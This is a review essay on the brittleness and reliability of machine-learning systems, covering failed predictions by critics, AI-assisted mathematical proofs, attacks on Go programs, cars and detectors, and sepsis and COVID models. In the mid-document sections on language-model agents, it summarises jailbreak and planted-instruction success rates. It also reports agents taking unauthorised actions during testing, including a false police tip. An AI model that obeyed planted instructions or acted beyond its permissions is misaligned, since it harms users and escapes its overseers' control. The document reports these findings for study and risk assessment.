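His main evidence was a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers. He used only even numbers for training. These end in 0 in binary, so the networks never had to write a final 1. They then failed on every odd number, turning 15 (1111) into 14 (1110), for example. Adding more units or layers did not help.

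Two rules fit the even numbers equally well: "copy every digit" and "copy every digit but the last, then write 0". The networks learned the second, unintended rule, like the network that told stars from moons by their position. This shows that training can select the wrong rule when several fit the data, but it doesn't rule out that some network could learn the right one. Marcus acknowledges that convolutional networks solve one class of such problems.

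### What the critics predicted

Chollet made the bolder predictions. He wrote that even with millions of product descriptions and the matching source code, nobody could train a deep-learning model to read a description and write the program. He considered anything that requires reasoning, including programming, applying the scientific method and long-term planning, to be out of reach for deep-learning models "no matter how much data you throw at ...". He thought more layers and training data would help only superficially.

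Marcus was more careful, qualifying most of his ten limits with "thus far". He wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, rather than abandon it. But he thought deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He went further in 2024, writing in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI had reached a plateau and that he believed its reliability problems could never be solved.

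Both were right that good results near the training data are weak evidence of good results further away. The COVID-19 models, for example, did much worse on a second set of chest X-rays. Marcus noted in 2018 that four years of research had produced no robust solution to adversarial examples, and there is still none.

Marcus's case for hybrids has held up in part. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he says that AI companies have surrounded their models with conventional programs since late 2023 but do not want to admit it. When the code of Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, became public by accident in March 2026, it had more than 500,000 lines. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. But that share does not measure how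 much reasoning happens outside the model. As Infobae explains, the outer program manages permissions, tools and memory, and the model supplies the knowledge.

Chollet's prediction about programming has failed, since Claude Code writes software from descriptions. He was writing about the techniques of 2017, and today's language models are trained differently and can work through a problem in many written steps. But they are still deep networks trained by gradient descent on a great deal of data, an approach he expected to bring only superficial improvement. He kept his low opinion of language models after the prediction failed. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls an older podcast in which Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years.

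### New mathematics in 2026

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function, except a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

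Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct. They used several independent checkers so that a bug in one would not let an error through. They also confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis itself and not a similar-looking statement.

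Alpöge gave Claude a strategy for the proof. In a note quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he explains that he planned to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he admitted he was not yet expert in the parts of the argument Claude had worked out.

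Marcus called the result "genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but thought that current AI could not have done it without extensive human guidance. That is a reason not to credit Claude alone, but Claude's own steps were still new, since they went beyond what its human partner knew. Marcus also objected that the proof was 250,000 pages long and hardly elegant. Alpöge has since explained that the page count was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines.

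The other result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true. Trying every combination of values takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method still needs exponentially many steps on the hardest formulas, at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its AI, that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, which experts had widely believed. The algorithm's running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c > 0. The machine-checked version proves a slightly weaker time limit than the written paper, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains, but it is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic announced a refutation by one of its own models on the same day, according to The Standard's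 *Shock, vindication, regret*. Less than ten years earlier, Chollet had written that even learning a sorting algorithm with a deep network was tremendously difficult.

By September 2026, AI systems had also saturated Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Benchmark scores are weaker evidence of discovery than solutions to open problems, because test questions can leak into training data, while an open problem has no solution to leak. In *When machines do math*, published in The Indian Express, a mathematician recalls assuming when ChatGPT was new that language models were incapable of original mathematical thinking, and concedes that the assumption "has not aged well".

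### Why brittleness does not rule out discovery

Adversarial examples show that a system fails on some inputs close to ordinary ones. No number of them can show that it is incapable of discovery, because that would mean failing on every attempt at every open problem. If the system proved even one new theorem, that would show it can make discoveries.

Discovery also tolerates mistakes if someone can recognise a correct answer. A model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, as Hindustan Times points out, because Lean accepts only those that pass its check. Suppose that a model fails 99% of the time and that its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is

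1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

If a model is right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 500 tasks without a mistake is only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Such a model may therefore be unfit for work in which every answer matters and nobody checks, even though a much less reliable model can be very good at finding proofs.

A defender of the original argument could reply that the proofs only recombine ideas from the training data, which may be true of some of the results. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. His first impression of the full proof was that it used something completely different. Human mathematicians also combine known ideas. Terence Tao said in March that proving the hypothesis would need either a new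 type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If a system can stay close to its training data and still find a proof that experts had sought for 167 years, staying close to the data is hardly a limit. The results are equally evidence against others who deny that machine learning can produce anything new, such as the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli.

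Lean's role supports Marcus's case for hybrids, since its checker is a symbolic system of the sort he wanted to combine with networks. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the checker's literal application of rules with the statistical workings of modern AI models. The checker lets mathematicians trust the result, but the result can't be credited to Lean alone, because a checker only accepts or rejects proofs that somebody or something else has to come up with.

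The strongest objection is that networks may find new things mainly where answers are easy to check. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how its system produced a large set of results in early October. He wrote that the results might be a step towards general intelligence, or might come from clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where computers can check the answers. Understanding AI likewise considers it possible that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. The proofs refute the claim that networks cannot find anything new, but they do not refute this narrower objection.

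### How weak play beats superhuman Go programs

Marcus gave the board game Go as an example of a stable world with fixed rules, where deep learning should work best. KataGo, a Go program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

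Researchers kept KataGo's network fixed and let the attacking program learn from many games against it. During play, the attacker could also consult a copy of that network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could make any legal move, whereas an attack on an image is restricted by a perturbation budget.

An early version of the attacker won by getting KataGo to end games too soon, under scoring rules made for computers. Go players objected that KataGo would have won these games under the rules people normally use. In the later attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it and loses a large part of the board, so the win does not depend on a scoring technicality.

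The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs can easily beat the attacker. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. The attacker also beat some other superhuman programs that it had not trained against. Letting KataGo search more moves made it harder to beat but did not remove the weakness.

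Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training KataGo on positions like those in the attack, alternating between training new attackers and retraining KataGo against them, and replacing its convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of the defended programs resisted the known attacks, but newly trained attackers won most of their games against every defended program. Most of the reliable attacks were again variations on the ring.

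KataGo is therefore both strong and vulnerable at the same task. The weakness hardly matters in ordinary games because good opponents rarely create such positions, which is probably also why KataGo's training against itself never corrected it. The comparison with people is not quite even, since nobody can search for a human champion's weaknesses by playing millions of games against an unchanging copy. But competent players do not need that protection against this attack, because they see that the ring is in danger.

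### Easy questions and consistent answers

A system can also be unreliable when nobody is attacking it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions, which shows whether a model that answers one version correctly also gets the others right.

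| Requirement | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Correct at least once in repeated attempts | 100% |
| Correct consistently, across attempts and related versions | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

The models could do the tasks, but not every time. Across the 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Part of the gap follows from arithmetic: if errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gives four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time. The lower score is the relevant one for a task that a machine has to repeat without supervision, though it need not indicate a further defect.

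Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less on pictures than on text. Reasoning cannot easily make up for a detail the model misperceived at the start.

These figures do not measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four tries, and they looked for failures that people would find absurd. The weakness is also shrinking. Kelly notes in the launch announcement, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026), that models had made significant progress on the exam in the previous six months.

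### Hostile inputs to language models

Language models also face attackers. Users may try to get a model to break its rules. Some models are agents, meaning they can take actions such as sending email, and someone may plant instructions in the web pages or messages that an agent reads.

Failure rates depend heavily on how many attempts an attacker gets. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a test of planted instructions against Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that the model withstood some attacks much more dependably than others. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.5, so these figures illustrate the pattern rather than current rates.

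A month later, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had examined, but that doing so had become much harder. Experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

Greater ability alone does not seem to make systems robust in this way. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, analysed a public competition in which people tried 1.8 million times to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. Just over 3% of attempts succeeded, but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. An agent's robustness had little correlation with its size or ability. As with the image classifiers, a persistent attacker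 could succeed even though most attempts failed.

### Limits on guarantees

The evidence that these weaknesses limit what we can guarantee about a system is much stronger than the evidence that they limit what it can do. For most large networks, nobody can yet guarantee a correct output on every input the system might receive, and neither a high average score nor superhuman skill provides that guarantee. KataGo's developers, for example, could not have inferred the ring attack from its record against people.

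People can sometimes get the guarantee from outside the network. With Lean, they don't need to trust Claude, because a wrong step in a proof would not pass. But that guarantee covers only the formal statement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but a reader who relied on the paper would have relied on an argument that nobody had checked. There is usually no such checker for a medical image or an email to an agent, so the network's own reliability matters far more in those cases.

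Whether these failures also count against a system's intelligence depends partly on how we define intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus understand general intelligence as flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations. They argue that success on individual tasks, even open mathematical problems, does not establish it. By that standard, a system that proves deep theorems but miscounts coffee mugs falls short. That is a reasonable objection to calling it generally intelligent, but it gives no reason to expect the system to fail to prove the next hard theorem.

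## How often do these weaknesses cause failures in deployed systems?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often these weaknesses cause failures in deployed systems, because few records include both the number of failures and how often the systems ran. Failures without an attacker are much better documented than successful adversarial attacks. For example, a sepsis alarm installed at hundreds of US hospitals missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it at one of them. Adversarial attacks that worked on researchers' own models mostly failed on commercial cars, and people who attack real systems seem to prefer simple tricks.

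### Altered road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) demonstrated an early attack on a real object in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers that looked like graffiti on a stop sign. A network then classified it as a speed limit sign in every photograph from the laboratory test and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

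The researchers had built this network themselves and knew all its parameters. It was also only a classifier, which labels a picture already cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene. One reply was titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that result but said they had since extended their attack to one detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) later reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving conditions.

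*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested sign-hiding attacks on four recent car models from best-selling US brands. The team rebuilt three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and designed two versions of each using publicly available models. The targets were stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Not every car recognises both, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version, and the team ran each one three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

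Laboratory results were a poor guide to how the attacks performed on these cars. Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked, and the other two, both on the stop sign in the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tried the attacks on unfamiliar models. The two attacks that worked had published success rates of only 18.9% and 46.1%, while the attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

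One reason may be that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past its position, even if it was visible for only a second and then hidden for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign on 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of drives. Memory makes an attack easier when the attacker wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. Over the same ten moments, an attack with an independent 10% chance of working at each would succeed on about 65% of drives.

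Memory cannot fully explain the results, however, because the car that missed the stop signs had this kind of memory and the one car without it resisted every attack.

The tests also covered only cars driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Three runs give little evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three about 6% of the time. A successful attack only removed a sign from the car's display, and an attentive driver could still have seen the sign itself.

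### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Some weaknesses that an attacker can exploit also cause errors when nobody is attacking. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an example in stereo cameras, which many autonomous vehicles and robots use to judge distance. A stereo system finds the same point in the images from two neighbouring cameras and measures how far it has shifted between them; nearer objects shift more. In a row of identical stripes, several matches look equally good, and the system may pick the wrong one. If the true shift is 20 pixels and the system measures 30, an object 30 metres away appears 20 metres away.

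Sara Rampazzi and her team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Conventional algorithms and AI models both made this kind of error, so deep learning is not the root cause. A striped fence can have the same effect, so Rampazzi calls the error a safety problem as well as a security problem.

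Her team also built defences for both kinds of system. They tested their approach in simulations and with a real vehicle at a controlled site, so the work shows that the error can happen but not how often on public roads. Attacks can also be less effective on physical objects than in digital images. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues found that simply repeating a texture misled depth estimates in digital tests but worked poorly on physical patches.

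### What attackers do in practice

The experiments above show what researchers can do, but real attackers may behave differently. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. By February 2023, they had found no real incident there that stemmed from adversarial examples.

They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords and other information. In July 2022 the company's detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts then had to sort. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, which is a case of distribution shift. When the researchers looked at a few of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades. *Evaluating the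 Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) gives an example of a simple trick from a real phishing page, which showed Facebook's lower-case logo in capitals and a different font.

The company's data could have missed the most successful attacks. They covered only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so a page altered well enough to be classified as harmless with high confidence would have been left out.

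Attackers probably use simple methods partly because they take less effort. Researchers often measure the effort of an attack by counting queries to the model, but this leaves out the attacker's own time. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

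Attackers also have to get past the whole system, and the neural network may be a small part of it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the layer where deep learning is most useful. The system also doesn't respond instantly, so an attacker gets little feedback. Testing the network alone would therefore overstate how easily spam gets through.

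*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers intrusion detection in computer networks, also reports no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection. It cites earlier work for this rather than making a new count. It adds that outsiders normally cannot see such a model's gradients and that these systems are not designed to answer queries from outsiders.

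Catalogues of attacks can make the threat to deployed systems look greater than it is. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases described as "real-world", mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public list of attacks on AI systems. Academics carried out some of these attacks without malice, sometimes against real products, and it was unclear who else would want to do so. In other cases, the attack would not have achieved a realistic attacker's goal. Such cases are evidence that a product is vulnerable, but they should not be counted as crimes.

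This evidence does not prove that attackers never use more advanced methods. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

### Attacks on AI agents

In November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026). It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of a system's life when they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index for them.

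The draft covers ways to mitigate attacks and manage their consequences. Planning for consequences makes sense if some attacks will succeed despite the defences. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* (2025) reports that the previous edition described theoretical barriers to robust AI and a lack of reliable benchmarks for defences, and warned that a defence has to work against unforeseen attacks. Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote both editions, told SC Media that organisations need to look for other ways to protect their infrastructure.

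The taxonomy helps a security team decide what to prepare for, but it does not measure how common each attack is.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

The best evidence on failures without an attacker comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a model's predictions with what happened to each patient. One example is a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection for which early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which makes health-records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

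*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Epic's documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

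Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of these cases and caught only 33%. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, about 18% of the total, but only about one in eight of them had sepsis. Only 183 of the septic patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics, so its alerts would have given doctors new information in only 7% of sepsis cases.

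Overfitting in the strict sense is an unlikely cause. The Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights, a much simpler method than deep learning. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. A model this simple has little capacity to memorise so much data.

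Study design explains at least part of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he says its analysis was not wrong. The Michigan team also excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

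Leakage, in which a model receives information that gives away the answer, probably contributed too. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, but doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. A model can therefore score well without telling doctors anything new. Differences between hospitals also mattered. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed.

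### Medical models that did better

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, based on decision trees, that each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, similar to Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 in the same health systems.

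For the table, the researchers set each hospital's alert threshold so that the new version caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

| Health system | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 35 | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 26 | 15.4% |
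| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 22 | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 21 | 20.0% |

The last column shows patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before blood test results were available. The model cannot make reliable predictions for them, so its sensitivity among all septic patients would be lower than 60%. It also still produces many false alarms, partly because sepsis is rare, so even a small error rate among the many patients without it produces more false alarms than true ones.

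Using the model may have affected its measured accuracy. An alert can lead a doctor to order antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and the study used those orders to decide who had sepsis. The rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version, which is evidence against a large effect. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

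Deep learning has succeeded at the same task. Duke University Hospital put a deep-learning system called Sepsis Watch into routine use, and *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a later test on 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments of another health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, reports that Sepsis Watch performed strongly across different health systems but that such results remain uncommon. The original Epic model was not a neural network and still failed, so the choice of method matters less here than the model's training data and whether hospitals check the model locally.

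### COVID-19 models that were not fit for use

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviews models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. The search found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020, and 61 remained for detailed review after the exclusion of those that were irrelevant or described their methods too poorly. None of the models was fit for clinical use, although many papers reported accuracies above 90%.

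Poor study design was the most widespread problem. Only 13 of the 61 papers reported a test on data from another source, and one of those had used the same data for training. This mistake is a form of leakage, and it was easy to make with public data sets. People combined existing collections and republished them under new names, sometimes without noticing that one collection already contained another. Researchers could then train and test a model on the same images while believing they came from separate sources.

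Many models could also take shortcuts, like those in the X-ray study by DeGrave and colleagues. Sixteen papers compared images of COVID-19 patients with a collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five. A model could do well on such data just by telling adults from children. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which other researchers removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which collection an image came from with an AUC of at least 0.92, and predict COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

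Overfitting is a plausible cause of failure, but a less certain one. Of the 32 diagnostic models with clear figures for data set size, 19 had fewer than 2,000 images for development, and only six were tested on more than 1,000. Roberts and colleagues warn that a whole research community can overfit a public data set when everyone tries to beat the same score. The Kaggle competitions showed little of this, and mainly where test sets were very small, as many were in the COVID-19 papers. The review assessed methods and did not measure how much each model had overfitted.

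The review shows that a published accuracy figure was a poor reason to deploy these models, but they were research models, so it does not measure how often deployed systems fail.

### What field records leave out

Many failures are never made public. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that four leading AI companies disclosed about 30 cases between July and October 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. He puts the true number at more than 80, though his company sells security services. These cases were not adversarial attacks, but the delays he lists show how long an incident can stay hidden. One model's false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days.

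Attacks can be even harder to detect, because a successful one may look like normal use. Participants in a NIST workshop said that ordinary security monitoring may miss instructions planted in an agent's input (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same system can respond differently the next time. If, for example, 100 successful attacks happen in a year and each has an independent 1% chance of being recognised and reported, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none appears in that year's public record.

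Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate unless we also knew how often the systems were used. Thirty incidents would be alarming in a thousand agent runs but might be acceptable in a billion. The sepsis studies are more informative because they counted every eligible patient, including those who triggered no alarm. Records also need to separate attacks from ordinary malfunctions, since the remedies differ. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering separate guidance for the two.

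Recorded attacks may also be few because few people have a reason to attack. A vandal who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down, which works on every car and requires no knowledge of neural networks. In tests of two attacks, one of the four commercial cars missed the altered stop sign in every run, so a lack of known attacks on a car is not evidence that it would withstand one. Attackers could have more reason to exploit the same weakness if more vehicles rely on cameras without a driver watching the road.

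## Which harms to people have been traced to these weaknesses?

The best-supported link between these weaknesses and harm to people is memorisation, because language models can reproduce personal details and, in a few cases, nearly whole copyrighted books. Researchers have also measured errors that fall mainly on one group and predictions that depend on chance, but most of this work used benchmark data and did not trace how the errors affected people. Two of the best-known harms from automated decisions had other causes. A health algorithm in the United States predicted the wrong quantity, and an Australian welfare scheme used no machine learning.

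### Errors concentrated in one group

When a good average hides poor results for a small group, that group can bear a large share of the mistakes. Suppose a model is right for 97% of the people in a group that makes up 95% of the population, and for 60% of everyone else:

0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9515

The system's overall accuracy is about 95%, yet 41% of its mistakes fall on 5% of the population. Developers who watch only overall accuracy could make this disparity worse without noticing. A change that raised accuracy by 1 point for the other 95% and cut it by 15 points for the 5% would still raise overall accuracy by 0.2 points.

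Enlarging a model can raise its error on a small group of people even as its average error falls. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They trained networks to tell from photographs of celebrities whether a person had blond hair. Hair colour was correlated with gender in the training data, so a network could use gender as a shortcut. The researchers gave small groups extra weight during training and measured the error separately for blond women, blond men, and women and men with other hair colours. Wider networks had a lower average error. But the error in the worst group rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to more than 60% for networks large enough to fit every training image. The worst group in those large networks was blond men.

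A second task was to tell water birds from land birds when the background usually matched the bird. The best small model had a worst-group error (the error rate on the group it classified least accurately) of 26.6%. Every model that fitted the training data exactly had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

Sagawa and colleagues think large models tend to choose the solution that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. They illustrate this with a simulation of 3,000 training examples, in which a misleading cue matched the label 90% of the time. The genuine cue was so noisy that a rule based on it alone would be right only about 84% of the time. A model therefore has to memorise 300 exceptions if it relies on the misleading cue and about 480 if it relies on the genuine one. A small model cannot memorise that many, and the extra weight on exceptions to the misleading cue pushes it towards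 the genuine cue.

Model size is therefore not harmful in itself. When the simulated groups were equally large, a model relying on the misleading cue would have had 1,500 exceptions, and large models did better on the worst group than small ones. In the photograph and bird datasets, discarding most of the majority's examples helped large models far more than giving the minority extra weight. Without either remedy, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

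Wrong guesses about hair colour do little harm, but the experiment is good evidence that exact fitting can increase errors for a small group when the model relies on a cue that is unreliable for that group. It does not establish how often this happens in systems that make decisions about people, or confirm the critic Dan McQuillan's claim that the victims are usually marginalised.

### When memorising helps rare cases

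Memorisation can also help small groups. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers data with a "long tail" of rare types, such as unusual bird species or common ones photographed from odd angles. He measures how far a model has memorised an example's label by comparing two probabilities:

memorisation = P(correct label when the example is in the training data) − P(correct label when it is not)

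Suppose the training data contain a single photograph of a rare type of bird. If that type makes up about one in n of all images, where n is the size of the training set, it will probably turn up again, and memorising its label will help. If it is far rarer, memorising the label is almost useless. The learner can't tell from one photograph which is true, so it has to memorise the useless cases to be sure of getting the useful ones.

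Fitting examples that are unique in the training data can improve accuracy substantially. Feldman calculates an example with 50,000 images and 50,000 types, in which the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the images are the only ones of their type, and a learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

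Limiting memorisation therefore lowers accuracy, and on this account the loss is greater for rare subgroups. Differential privacy limits memorisation through a mathematical guarantee that no single training example can affect the result much. Feldman cites a study in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers. A developer who uses it to protect everyone's data may make the model less accurate for the people least represented in that data.

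This is consistent with the results on hair colour. Feldman assumes that fitting one example improves predictions for others of its type, but that assumption failed for the large networks, which fitted the blond men in the training data and still misclassified new ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends his argument, suggesting that memorised rare examples also help models handle new combinations of features. But it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical data, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025).

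### Uneven protection against attack

Adversarial training makes networks more robust on average, but it protects some classes of image much better than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured this in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, using CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. The table gives error rates for four classes, with attacks limited to the standard budget of 8/255.

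| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, ordinary training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training gave every class some protection, but cats gained the least and lost the most accuracy on unaltered images. If all errors count equally, adversarial training reduces the number of errors on car images once attackers alter more than about 6% of them. For cat images, the threshold is about 58%.

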